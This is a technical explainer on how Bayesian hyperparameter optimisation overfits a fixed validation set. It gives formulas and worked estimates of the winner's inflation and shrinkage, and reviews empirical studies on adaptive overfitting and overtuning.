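# Overfitting the Validation Set with Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimisation

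## What Bayesian optimisation does with a validation score

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for a process when each attempt takes a lot of time or money and no known formula links the settings to the result. Engineers apply it to production processes and chemists to the search for drugs. Its main use in machine learning is hyperparameter tuning, which means choosing the model settings that must be in place before training begins. DeepMind tuned its Go program AlphaGo this way, and the program's win rate in self-play rose from 50% to 66.5%, according to Franceschi, Donini and colleagues in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024).

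Bayesian optimisation uses a validation score to guide its search, and that score comes from a limited number of examples. Any limited sample has quirks, so if the search tries enough settings on the same sample and keeps the one that scores best, it will choose that setting partly because it happens to suit the quirks. This is usually called overfitting the validation set, and it can happen even when the search software works as intended.

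### Hyperparameters and the data that score them

Training a model produces its parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Hyperparameters are chosen before training and include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of layers and the strength of the penalty on complicated solutions. Franceschi and colleagues give an example from a 2015 study in which Yogatama and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It had seven hyperparameters. Four controlled how text was converted to numbers, for instance how many consecutive words to count as one unit and whether to drop very common words. The other three controlled training: the type of penalty, its strength (from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵) and how precisely to solve the resulting equations. A configuration is one complete choice of all seven.

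A penalty only worsens the fit to the training data, so choosing its strength by minimising training error would always select the weakest one available. The usual approach is therefore to fit the model on a training set, score each configuration on a separate validation set, and hold out a test set until the end. The test set is needed because the validation examples have helped to choose the configuration and no longer count as new. Franceschi and colleagues mention the test set only in a footnote.

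The simplest way to score a configuration is holdout, which splits the data once, trains the model on one part and scores it on the other. A larger validation set leaves less data for training, so the model looks worse than one trained on all the data would, while a smaller one makes the score noisier. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes this trade-off and suggests training on two thirds of the data as a rule of thumb.

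K-fold cross-validation splits the data into k equal parts. It trains the model k times, each time holding out a different part and scoring the model on it, then averages the scores to get the configuration's score. Every example is used for validation once, but each configuration requires k training runs. Repeated cross-validation repeats this procedure with new random partitions and averages the results, which makes most sense on small datasets.

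Averaging over k folds makes the score less noisy, but by less than averaging k independent results would, because the training sets overlap heavily. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard correction for this. With ten folds, the correction puts the variance of the average at about 0.21 times the variance between folds, compared with 0.1 times if the folds were independent. Cross-validation scores are therefore still noisy, and a search that uses them can still favour configurations that scored well by luck.

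### The error that matters and the error on the screen

Write λ for a configuration and M_λ for the model that training produces with it. Let L be the loss, a number for how wrong one prediction is (for a classifier, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). Makarova and colleagues set two quantities side by side:

f(λ) = E[ L(y, M_λ(x)) ], the expected loss on a new example (x, y) from the same source as the data

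f̂(λ) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, M_λ(xᵢ)), the average loss over the n examples in the validation set

The goal of tuning is a low f, but computing f would take unlimited data. The search therefore minimises f̂ and has no access to f. The two generally differ, so the search could find the exact minimum of f̂ and still return a configuration with a higher f than another it had already tried.

The difference between f̂(λ) and f(λ) that comes from having finite data is validation noise. The word "noise" can mislead here. On a fixed split this noise does not flicker from one measurement to the next: train the same configuration again with the same random seed and the same score comes back, with the same error inside it. Repeating a trial can show how much the result depends on the seed, but only different validation examples can show how much it depends on the split. (Some searches do redraw the split for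 every configuration, which is a remedy in its own right.)

### The loop, step by step

A trial means training a model with one configuration and scoring it on the validation data. Bayesian optimisation begins with a few trials at random or evenly spread configurations to get initial data. The number of initial trials doesn't seem to matter much. In *mlr3mbo*, a paper on their R package of that name, Becker, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tried using 5%, 10% and 25% of the tuning budget (here, the total number of trials) for this phase, found no substantial difference, and settled on 5%. Their budget formula gives 180 trials for a model with four hyperparameters, so nine of them would be initial trials.

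Next the software fits a surrogate model to the trials so far. The surrogate is a regression model that takes a configuration and predicts its validation score, with an uncertainty attached. It costs almost nothing to query, whereas a real trial may take hours. The classical surrogate is a Gaussian process, which rests on the assumption that similar configurations get similar scores. A function called the kernel, k(λ, λ′), states how strongly the scores of two configurations should go together. After t trials with scores y = (y₁, …, y_t), the prediction for any configuration λ is a bell curve with this mean and variance:

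μ(λ) = kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(λ) = k(λ, λ) − kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k

The vector k holds the kernel values between λ and each configuration already tried, the matrix K holds the kernel values between each pair of tried configurations, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the modelled noise variance of each score. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores. The variance is small near tried configurations and grows with distance from them.

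The textbook chapter *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Feurer and Hutter, 2019) sets s² to zero, so the surrogate's mean runs exactly through every observed score, including the lucky ones. A larger s² lets the surrogate smooth an outlying score towards its neighbours.

Another popular approach, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), splits past trials into a good group (typically the best 15%) and the rest, then estimates the density of each group across the search space. It proposes configurations from regions where good trials are common and the others are rare.

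With a surrogate in hand, the software needs a rule for choosing the next trial, and that rule is the acquisition function. The commonest is expected improvement. If f_min is the best score so far and Y(λ) the surrogate's uncertain prediction, then

EI(λ) = E[ max(f_min − Y(λ), 0) ]

which for a bell-curve prediction works out as

EI(λ) = (f_min − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (f_min − μ)/σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. The first term rewards a good predicted score and the second rewards uncertainty. Suppose the best validation error so far is 20%. Candidate A has a predicted error of 19% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and candidate B has 21% with a standard deviation of 4. Expected improvement comes to about 1.08 points for A and 1.15 for B, so the next trial goes to B, although B's predicted error is worse than what the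 search already has. Other rules strike the balance differently. The mlr3mbo package now defaults to a lower confidence bound, the predicted error minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

f_min is an observed score, so if the best trial so far was partly lucky, every later candidate has to beat a score that includes that luck.

The software then runs the chosen trial, adds the result to its record, refits the surrogate and repeats the process until the budget runs out. The configuration with the best validation score so far is called the incumbent, and most searches return the last incumbent. The main alternative, which Bischl and colleagues describe, is to return the configuration with the best predicted score under the surrogate, which reduces the influence of any single freak result.

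Bayesian optimisation is very effective at lowering the measured score. Becker and colleagues tested their package on tuning benchmarks that use a fitted model in place of real training runs. They scaled the results so that 0 is what random search, which draws each configuration independently of past scores, achieves on the same budget, and 1 is what it achieves with a million trials. On problems with purely numerical hyperparameters, their final setup scored 1.19. This result shows how well the setup finds low values of the function it is given, which in real tuning is f̂.

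### Tools in current use

Several free packages run this loop. Optuna (2026), a Python package maintained by the company Preferred Networks, reached version 5.1.0 on 16 November 2026. Its default method was still TPE in July, according to *Optuna Cheatsheet* (Balamuta, 2026), but Optuna planned an improved default for version 5, which came out in September. Optuna also offers a Gaussian process search with expected improvement, according to its extension site, OptunaHub. *SMAC3* (2021) describes a package that can use a random forest as its surrogate, which suits search spaces where some hyperparameters exist only if another takes a certain value. Ax and HEBO are two other packages. Becker and colleagues compared their own package with these four, using 2025 versions. On numerical problems, theirs performed about as well as Ax, HEBO and one variant of SMAC3, and better than Optuna's defaults.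 On problems with mixed and conditional hyperparameters, they found no significant differences among the packages that could handle such problems.

The sample program on Optuna's own page shows roughly how people ordinarily use the library. It runs 100 trials on a dataset of Californian house prices, and each trial chooses between two kinds of regression model and sets one hyperparameter for the chosen model. Every trial measures its error on the same fixed holdout split. At the end, the user reads off the best configuration and its error, which is the lowest of 100 validation errors. The program has no test set. Becker and colleagues describe the estimate from a similar example for their own package as over-optimistic.

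### Two different harms

Reading off the best value can cause two problems, which an invented example helps distinguish. A team tunes a text classifier for 60 trials, scoring each on the same 400 validation documents. Four trials set a new best score. The last column gives the true error on new documents, which the team cannot see.

| Trial | Mistakes on 400 documents | Validation error | True error |
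|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| 9 | 84 | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| 22 | 78 | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| 57 | 74 | 18.5% | 21.5% |

If the team had stopped at trial 22, it would have suffered only the first harm. It would have reported an error of 19.5% for a model whose true error is 20.5%, but the choice of model would have been sound, because tuning had kept lowering the incumbent's true error until then.

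By trial 57, the reported score is three points too good, and the team has replaced a better configuration with a worse one on the basis of four documents. The 35 further trials raised the chosen model's true error by one point.

The first harm affects the reported score and is called the validation–test gap, or meta-overfitting. The second affects the model itself. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call it overtuning and point out that a gap is necessary for overtuning but not sufficient. If every validation error were exactly two points too low, every reported score would be wrong, but the configurations would still be ranked correctly. The choice of configuration can suffer only when the gap differs from one configuration to the next.

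Schneider and colleagues think the gap is the less important of the two for tuning, since a search uses validation scores mainly to rank configurations. That seems right for someone who only wants a good model to deploy, but the gap matters more to someone who plans to publish the score or compare it with another method's.

### The hand-tuned baseline

People usually compare scores, because an error of 18.5% means little unless one knows what else was achievable. Very often the comparison is with a hand-tuned baseline, a method whose hyperparameters a person set by judgement after a few trials or an uncounted number of them. Beating the baseline is meant to show that the new model or the automatic search gives an improvement that a competent person would not have achieved anyway. In an influential 2012 case, Snoek and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation on a small image-recognition network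 and, according to Franceschi and colleagues, cut its test error by 3% compared with settings that a human expert had found. Much of the field's interest in Bayesian optimisation followed from that result.

A comparison between models depends on how well the baseline is tuned. In the review-classification study, logistic regression with all seven hyperparameters tuned reached 91.56% accuracy, while two convolutional neural networks, the state of the art at the time, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. Franceschi and colleagues attribute part of the linear model's success to tuning how the text was converted to numbers, a step that other researchers had fixed in advance. Against a less thoroughly tuned linear model, much of the neural networks' apparent advantage would have come from the difference in tuning. Feurer and Hutter conclude more generally that methods can be compared fairly only if they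 all get the same level of tuning for the problem at hand.

A baseline tuned by hand can also overfit the validation set. A person who looks at each score before choosing the next trial is searching adaptively too, and Franceschi and colleagues warn that this can unintentionally exploit patterns in the validation data. Unlike automated search, manual tuning is seldom logged, so readers usually cannot tell how many trials produced the baseline's score.

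## Estimating how much of the best score is luck

Before tuning, a team can estimate how far its best validation accuracy will probably exceed the true accuracy, using the accuracy it expects, the number of validation examples and the number of trials. For example, suppose the validation set has 500 examples, the budget is 250 trials and, at first, that every configuration has a true accuracy of exactly 85%. Real configurations differ in quality, but under this assumption any score above 85% must be luck.

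### The noise in a single score

The model gets each validation example either right or wrong, so its score varies between validation sets as the share of heads varies between runs of 500 tosses of a biased coin. The standard deviation of the score, or standard error, is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) ≈ 0.016

which is 1.6 percentage points. About two thirds of validation sets of this size would give a score between 83.4% and 86.6%. For a loss that isn't simply right or wrong, the standard error is the standard deviation of the loss across examples, divided by √n.

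On its own, one such score is too high about as often as it is too low. Picking the highest of many scores upsets that balance, and a blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), has a short proof. Let aᵢ be the true accuracy of configuration i and vᵢ its validation score. Let k be the configuration with the highest score and m the one that is truly best. Then v_k ≥ v_m, because k won, and a_m ≥ a_k, because m is best. Putting the two together gives

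v_k − a_k ≥ v_m − a_m

The choice of m doesn't depend on the scores, so v_m − a_m is zero on average. The winner's excess, v_k − a_k, is therefore at least zero on average, and it averages exactly zero only if the search always picks the truly best configuration. This excess is selection-based overfitting, the part of the validation–test gap that comes purely from picking the best of many noisy scores.

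The excess depends on how much the scores vary. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) splits the error of a selection score into bias and variance and argues that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias. A bias shared by every configuration doesn't change their ranking, but a large variance can make almost any configuration score best.

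### The best of 250 scores

If the noise is independent from one configuration to the next, each score is 85% plus σ times a draw from the standard normal curve. The best score is then 85% plus σ times the largest of T draws, where T is the number of trials. The chance that all T draws fall below x is Φ(x)ᵀ, so the expected maximum is

E_T = ∫ x · T φ(x) Φ(x)ᵀ⁻¹ dx

This integral has no general closed form, but numerical values are easy to find. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 1.16 for five draws and 2.75 for 200, and its fitted curve gives 2.82 for 250. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* provides the formula (0.2069 ln ln T + 0.942)⁴, which also gives 2.82 for T = 250 and is easy to compute in a spreadsheet.

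If the noise is independent, the expected inflation is 2.82 × 1.6, or about 4.5 points. The team would report roughly 89.5% after choosing among 250 models that are all 85% accurate.

Many texts use √(2 ln T) in place of E_T. It comes from a neat argument. For any positive number c,

exp(c · E[max Zᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(c · max Zᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(c Zᵢ)] = T exp(c²/2)

Taking logarithms gives E[max Zᵢ] ≤ (ln T)/c + c/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at c = √(2 ln T), where it equals √(2 ln T). The argument doesn't require the draws to be independent. The upper bound is loose, though. For 250 trials it is 3.32, while the true value is 2.82, and for five trials it is 1.79, while the true value is 1.16.

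### Why shared validation examples reduce the luck

The 4.5 points would apply if each configuration were scored on its own 500 fresh examples. Most searches score all the configurations on the same 500. If those happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't affect which configuration comes first.

Hiltunen and Rho (2026), in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*, use a standard way of writing such noise. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the noise in score i is

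σ(√ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ)

where Z₀ is common to all the scores and each Zᵢ belongs to one configuration. The common part is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the contest, and it averages zero over validation sets. The expected inflation is therefore

σ √(1 − ρ) E_T

Owen and Steck (1962) derived this result in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, obtaining the moments of the ordered values for any common correlation from the moments for independent values.

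If ρ is 0.75, then √(1 − ρ) is 0.5, and the inflation falls from 4.5 points to about 2.25. The shared luck still moves every score up or down by about 1.4 points, depending on the validation set. The best score averages 87.25%, but a particular team could easily see 86% or 88.5%.

To find ρ, a team can count how often two configurations differ in being right. Let d be the share of examples on which exactly one of the two is right. For two configurations with the same accuracy p,

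d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

At 85% accuracy and ρ = 0.75, d is about 6%, or 32 of the 500 examples. Substituting this into the inflation formula removes both p and ρ:

inflation ≈ E_T √(d / 2n)

Before the search begins, the team can estimate how much of the best score will be luck by training two or three pilot configurations and counting how often their answers disagree on the validation set.

Some evidence suggests that 0.75 is a little high. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large photo-recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. With their average accuracy of 75.6%, that implies a ρ of about 0.6. They also ran an automatic search over network designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Pairs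 drawn from twenty randomly chosen designs agreed on 97.5% of images at 96.8% accuracy, which again implies about 0.6. In the running example, ρ = 0.6 would mean disagreement on about 51 examples and an inflation of 2.85 points. Configurations that share one architecture may agree more often, which is a good reason to count the disagreements directly.

Hiltunen and Rho estimate ρ from the spread of the scores, and their simulations suggest that about 20 scores are enough. If all the configurations were equally good, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.8 points with ρ = 0.75, compared with 1.6 if the noise were independent. In a real search, differences in quality also widen the spread, which would make the estimate of ρ too low. The method therefore suits repeated runs of one configuration better than a whole search.

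Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, directly tested the effect of sharing questions between configurations. They ran one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight combinations of prompting style and sampling temperature, and took each combination's accuracy on 4,000 exam questions as its true accuracy. They then drew small samples of questions 20,000 times and recorded how far the best score exceeded the best true accuracy. The excess averaged 3.09 points when all eight combinations answered the same 64 questions, and 18.87 points when the 64 questions were split so that each combination had its own eight. Most of that difference comes from scoring each combination on eight questions instead of 64.

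They also checked the bell-curve assumption. A Gaussian model with matching correlations predicted an excess of 3.05 points for the shared questions, very close to what they measured. The model overestimated the excess when there were few examples and accuracies were near 100%, predicting 7.6 to 7.9 points in three cases where the real excess was 2.1 to 2.4. The running example, with 500 examples and 85% accuracy, is far from those conditions. Their theorems bound the excess for noise of any shape, as long as no two scores are negatively correlated. With 250 trials, though, the bound is about 25 points, which is too loose to be useful because it would allow an accuracy of 110%.

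### More examples or fewer trials

The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets and for a validation set of 5,000 examples, where σ is 0.5 points. The last three columns give the expected inflation in percentage points.

| Trials | Expected maximum E_T | 500 examples, independent noise | 500 examples, ρ = 0.75 | 5,000 examples, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.86 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
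| 25 | 1.97 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 2.82 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| 2,500 | 3.50 | 5.59 | 2.79 | 0.88 |

Ten times as much validation data cuts the inflation by a factor of about 3.2, whereas cutting the trials from 250 to 25 lowers it by less than a third. Even five trials inflate the score by nearly a point on 500 examples. (Two methods tuned with different numbers of trials therefore bring different amounts of luck to a comparison.)

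All these figures rest on the assumption that the configurations were chosen before any were scored. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier scores to choose new configurations, and only measurement on real data can show how much that changes the gap.

### When configurations really differ

Real configurations differ in quality, so the best score is less inflated, because a configuration can score highest by being better. But a wrong choice now gives a worse model, which couldn't happen when all the candidates were equal.

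Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with equally spaced true values and noise with a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equal, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With a spacing of 1, it is 0.54 too high and the best option wins 73% of the time. With a spacing of 3, it is 0.07 too high and the best option wins 98% of the time. Their 2006 paper had put these errors far too low. In the running example, the noise not shared between configurations has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), or 0.8 points, so a spacing of 1 corresponds to three configurations with true accuracies of 84.2%, 85.0% and 85.8%.

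With many configurations it helps to assume that their true accuracies follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. Write s for the 0.8 points of noise. The best estimate of a configuration's true accuracy, given its validation score v, is then

E[a | v] = m + w(v − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each score towards the mean. It follows from Tweedie's formula, which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes for genetic studies, where researchers face the same problem after picking the variants with the largest apparent effects. In the present notation Tweedie's formula is

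E[a | v] = v + s² · d/dv log p(v)

where p(v) is the density of the scores. Here the scores follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ² + s², so the derivative is −(v − m)/(τ² + s²), and the shrinkage formula follows.

The missing numbers come from the search log. The variance of the recorded scores, S², is roughly τ² + s², so w = 1 − s²/S². Suppose the 250 scores average 85.0% with a standard deviation of 1.28 points, and the best is 88.6%. Then w = 1 − 0.64/1.64 = 0.61, and the estimated true accuracy of the best-scoring configuration is 85.0 + 0.61 × 3.6 = 87.2%. About 1.4 points of the best score were luck. The 87.2% still includes the shared luck Z₀, which shifted both the average and the best score, so it remains uncertain by about 1.4 points either way.

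The table below shows the expected results of 250 trials as the true spread τ grows, with the noise fixed at 0.8 points.

| True spread τ | Best validation score | Its true accuracy | Best true accuracy among the 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.25% | 85.00% | 85.00% |
| 0.3 points | 87.40% | 85.30% | 85.85% |
| 1 point | 88.61% | 87.20% | 87.82% |
| 2 points | 91.07% | 90.24% | 90.64% |

Inflation is greatest in the top row, where it does no harm to the choice because all configurations are equally good. The loss from choosing wrongly is greatest, at roughly two thirds of a point, when the true spread is slightly smaller than the noise. Overtuning can't exceed this loss, because it is measured only against configurations that led the search at some point. Viakhirev and colleagues found the same pattern in their language-model test, where the best score was 3.09 points too high but the chosen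 combination was only 0.44 points worse than the best available.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, found that the bias in the winning option's estimate was largest with small samples, high noise and near-ties. When one option was clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate often had the smallest error because the corrections added noise.

Shrinkage makes the reported score less inflated but usually doesn't change which configuration is chosen. If every score has the same noise, every score gets the same w, so their order doesn't change. The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose configuration A scores 88.6% with noise of 0.8 points, and configuration B scores 88.2% with noise of 0.4 points because its score is based on more data. With τ = 1, A shrinks to 87.2% and B to 87.8%, so B is the better choice.

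The formula depends on the assumed bell curve. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that shrunken estimates have no bias, even for the winner, but only if the assumed spread of true values is the real one. If the assumed spread is too wide, too much luck remains in the estimates. This can easily happen with a search log, because a few terrible early trials, such as those where the learning rate makes training diverge, inflate S² and push w towards 1. Leaving such trials out before computing the mean and variance is safer. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) uses a more elaborate method that gives each item its own shrinkage parameter as well as a common one, to allow for a few true values far from the rest.

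### Selections that nobody counted

In these formulas, T should be the total number of times someone compared validation scores and kept the better one. The tuning software's trial count usually omits some of these comparisons.

The best epoch is the commonest case. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and many training programs score the model after each epoch and keep the best version. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, count N training runs with q checkpoints each as Nq validation queries and bound the expected optimism by

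σ √(2 ln(Nq))

With 250 trials of 40 epochs each there are 10,000 queries, and the bound is 6.9 points. Pintelas and Livieris conclude that more runs or checkpoints inevitably make the overfitting worse, but their inequality gives only an upper limit on the optimism and doesn't show that it grows with more queries. Checkpoints from one run are also very similar, so most of the 10,000 scores add little new luck. Multiplying E_T by the 0.8 points of noise gives a more realistic range for the inflation, from 2.25 points with T = 250 to 3.1 points with T = 10,000.

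The practice is common in well-known code. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, point out that the official example program for the deep-learning library PyTorch evaluates after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. For some small tasks, the developers of the language model BERT restarted training several times with different random seeds and kept the run that scored best on the development (validation) set. Five restarts for each of 250 configurations would produce 1,250 scores and raise the inflation in the running example from 2.25 to at most about 2.6 points.

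*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found that validation scores predicted test scores reasonably well when the hyperparameters varied, but when only the seed varied, choosing the best validation score was close to choosing at random. Viakhirev and colleagues found slightly larger real differences between seeds. Most of the best seed's advantage was luck, but some was real, since sixteen seeds of one small classifier differed by up to 2.4 points in true accuracy. The real part of the advantage belongs to that one trained model, so a team that retrains the winning configuration from a new seed loses it.

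Choosing a threshold adds a third layer of selection. A classifier that outputs a probability needs a threshold above which it answers "yes", and a team may try 19 of them, from 0.05 to 0.95, on the validation set for every trained model. With 250 trials, that makes 4,750 scores. But neighbouring thresholds give the same answer on nearly every example, so choosing between them adds little luck. If two thresholds disagree on 1% of the 500 examples, the noise that separates them, √(d/2n), is about 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for two configurations.

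## How a search that learns from past scores differs from random search

The estimates of luck so far apply to random search, which would draw the same 250 configurations whatever the validation scores were. In Bayesian optimisation, a lucky score can lead the search to try more configurations like it. If those also score well by luck, the search overfits in a way that random search can't.

### Luck as a landscape

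Fregonara and colleagues write a score as the sum of two terms. In the notation used here,

v(λ) = a(λ) + b(λ)

where v(λ) is the validation accuracy of configuration λ, a(λ) is its true accuracy and b(λ) is its luck on this particular validation set. Because luck on a fixed split is repeatable, b depends on the hyperparameters just as a does.

Nearby configurations have similar luck because they produce similar models, which make mistakes on the same examples. Take two configurations with the same true accuracy p, and let d be the share of examples on which exactly one of them is right. Rearranging the earlier formula for d gives the correlation between their luck:

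ρ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

At 85% accuracy, two models with slightly different learning rates might differ on five of 500 validation examples, which gives a correlation ρ of 0.96. A linear model and a set of decision trees might differ on 50, which gives 0.61. The earlier estimates used one value of ρ for every pair, but in a real search space ρ falls as configurations get further apart.

Across the search space, b is high in regions where the models happen to suit these 500 examples and low where they don't. With another validation set, those regions would be in different places, but a would be the same.

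### What the surrogate learns

Nearby configurations tend to have both similar true performance and similar luck on the validation split. The surrogate fits the sum of the two, and the scores from a single split aren't enough to tell how much of a promising region's advantage is real. The surrogate's noise setting doesn't solve this, because it smooths away variation that neighbours don't share, such as the effect of the seed, while luck on the split raises neighbouring scores together.

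In the earlier shrinkage example, true accuracies had a standard deviation of 1 point, and the luck that differs between configurations had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Suppose a configuration scores 2 points above the average, and a neighbour's true accuracy and luck each have a correlation of 0.9 with that configuration's. The neighbour's expected score is then 1.8 points above the average, of which about 1.1 points are real and 0.7 are luck. The neighbour is a good choice for the next trial because it is probably better than average, but its score will probably be inflated too, even before anyone selects the configuration with the best score. A configuration drawn at random has no such expected inflation.

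A validation score is the sum of a configuration's true accuracy and its luck on the validation examples, so a search that follows past scores tends to find models that are both better and luckier, in proportions that change as the search goes on. Early in a search, a bad learning rate may lower accuracy by 20 points, which is too much for luck on 500 examples to hide. Among the best configurations, true differences may shrink to a tenth of a point while luck still varies by half a point. Fregonara and colleagues state that tuning works only if the true difference between two configurations is larger than the difference in their luck. As a search concentrates on a small, good region, it moves towards configurations that don't meet this condition.

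### Measuring the drift

Adaptive overfitting is the part of the validation–test gap that comes from using past validation scores to propose new configurations. It adds to selection-based overfitting, which also affects random search. Separating the two requires recording the test score of every configuration tried, not only those that set a new best validation score.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn ran such an experiment on 48 classification and 16 regression datasets in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). The search chose the data preparation steps, the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters. On each dataset, they ran random search and SMAC3 100 times each, with 250 trials per run. They split datasets with more than 3,000 examples into 1,000 for training, 500 for validation and the rest for testing, and split smaller ones 40/20/40.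 The searches had no access to the test scores. Including the extra runs described below, the study trained 6.6 million models.

The study tracked two averages over 100 repetitions. The first is the gap of the incumbent after each trial, which is the gap a user would get by stopping there. The second is the gap of the configuration proposed at trial t, whether or not it became the incumbent, so picking winners can't affect it. With random search, the second average should stay near zero throughout, because the proposals don't depend on the scores. If it rises with t under Bayesian optimisation, the search is drifting towards configurations that score well by luck.

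After a strict correction for testing many datasets at once, the average gap rose significantly with trial number in 25 of 29 classification datasets with two classes and 16 of 19 with more, but in only 3 of 16 regression datasets. Schröder and colleagues don't explain why regression differs. Their test is a rank correlation between trial number and average gap, so these counts measure how widespread the rise is, not how large.

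The most detailed figures on the size of this effect come from adult, a dataset of 48,842 census records with a yes-or-no target. The first configurations that SMAC3 proposed had no gap on average, and the last ones had a gap of about 0.8 points. After 250 trials, the incumbent's gap was 2.2 points. Roughly a third of that gap was already present in the average late proposal, and picking the highest scorer added most of the rest. The incumbent's gap is close to the 2.25 points that the earlier calculation gave for 250 equally good configurations and 500 examples, but the agreement is partly accidental, since that calculation ignored real differences in quality and any drift.

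Ten-fold cross-validation reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On the adult dataset, the incumbent's gap fell to 1.3 points and the late proposals' gap to about 0.5. Schröder and colleagues ran cross-validation on four two-class datasets and found significant drift on all four. The final gaps ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 points and averaged 1.8. They obtained test scores by averaging the ten fold models' results, without retraining on all the data, so a larger training set couldn't hide part of the gap. On the two-class datasets with holdout, the final gap averaged 3.3 points, with a median of 2.3. On datasets with more classes, the average was 2.9 and the median 2.3.

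Schröder and colleagues varied the validation set from 100 to 10,000 examples on the same four datasets and kept 1,000 examples for training. On the adult dataset, the incumbent's gap under SMAC3 was 1.1 times the gap under random search with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times with 5,000. They conclude that adaptive overfitting persists with large validation sets.

The proposals' rising gap is better evidence for that than the ratio, which could grow even if the search learned nothing about luck. Under the earlier bell-curve model, the expected gap of the best of T configurations is

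E_T s² / √(τ² + s²)

where τ is the spread of true accuracy among the configurations tried, s is the luck that differs between them and E_T is the expected maximum. Suppose random search tries configurations with a true spread of 2 points, while Bayesian optimisation, which spends its trials in good regions, tries configurations with a spread of 0.5 points. If s is 0.8 points at 500 examples, as before, the ratio between the two gaps is 1.4 with 100 examples and 3.6 with 5,000. These numbers come from choosing among near-equals, which is ordinary selection-based overfitting. The spreads are invented, but they show that a ratio like the measured one doesn't need a surrogate that has learned the landscape of luck.

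Despite the larger gap, Bayesian optimisation found configurations with better test performance than random search did, but its advantage was smaller than the validation scores suggested. On the adult dataset, after a certain number of trials, the validation score kept improving while neither search found noticeably better configurations for the test set.

### Whether the chosen model gets worse

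A growing gap doesn't show that the search has replaced a good model with a worse one. Schneider and colleagues studied this second harm, overtuning, using searches that Nagler and colleagues had run in 2024. The data cover ten two-class datasets, four learning algorithms, combined training and validation sets of 500 to 5,000 examples, and both holdout and cross-validation. Each search ran for 250 trials and optimised ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to estimate the effect of the search method while allowing for the other factors. The results below are converted from their coefficients, with points on a 0–100 scale.

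| Compared with random search | HEBO | SMAC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of any overtuning | 9% higher | 21% higher |
| Size of overtuning where it occurs, relative to the improvement from tuning | 26% smaller | 23% smaller |
| Final validation–test gap | 0.16 points larger (not significant) | 0.38 points larger |
| Final test regret | 0.21 points lower | 0.03 points lower (not significant) |

Test regret is the incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any configuration that the same search tried. Schneider and colleagues take HEBO's lower regret as a sign that it finds configurations that generalise better. They suggest that the surrogate smooths over noise and so guides the search towards regions that perform well reliably. This explanation fits isolated lucky scores, which smoothing can remove, but not luck shared by many neighbouring configurations.

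Two of the measures favour Bayesian optimisation partly because of how they are defined. The size of overtuning is a share of the best improvement over the first configuration tried, so the same loss is a smaller share for a search that improves more. Regret depends on what else the search tried, so it will be low if most trials are nearly as good as each other, even if none is excellent. Schneider and colleagues caution that searches with different trials should be compared on final test performance. The gap was larger with SMAC3 in both studies.

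In a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) found more meta-overfitting and overtuning with Bayesian optimisation than with random search. Agbaria used Optuna's TPE and random search to tune four language models, with 2 to 33 million parameters, on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering yes-or-no questions about a text. Each search had 30 trials, and each combination ran 30 times. The two methods had similar meta-overfitting gaps in early trials, but random search's gap then levelled off while TPE's kept growing. TPE also ended with more overtuning.

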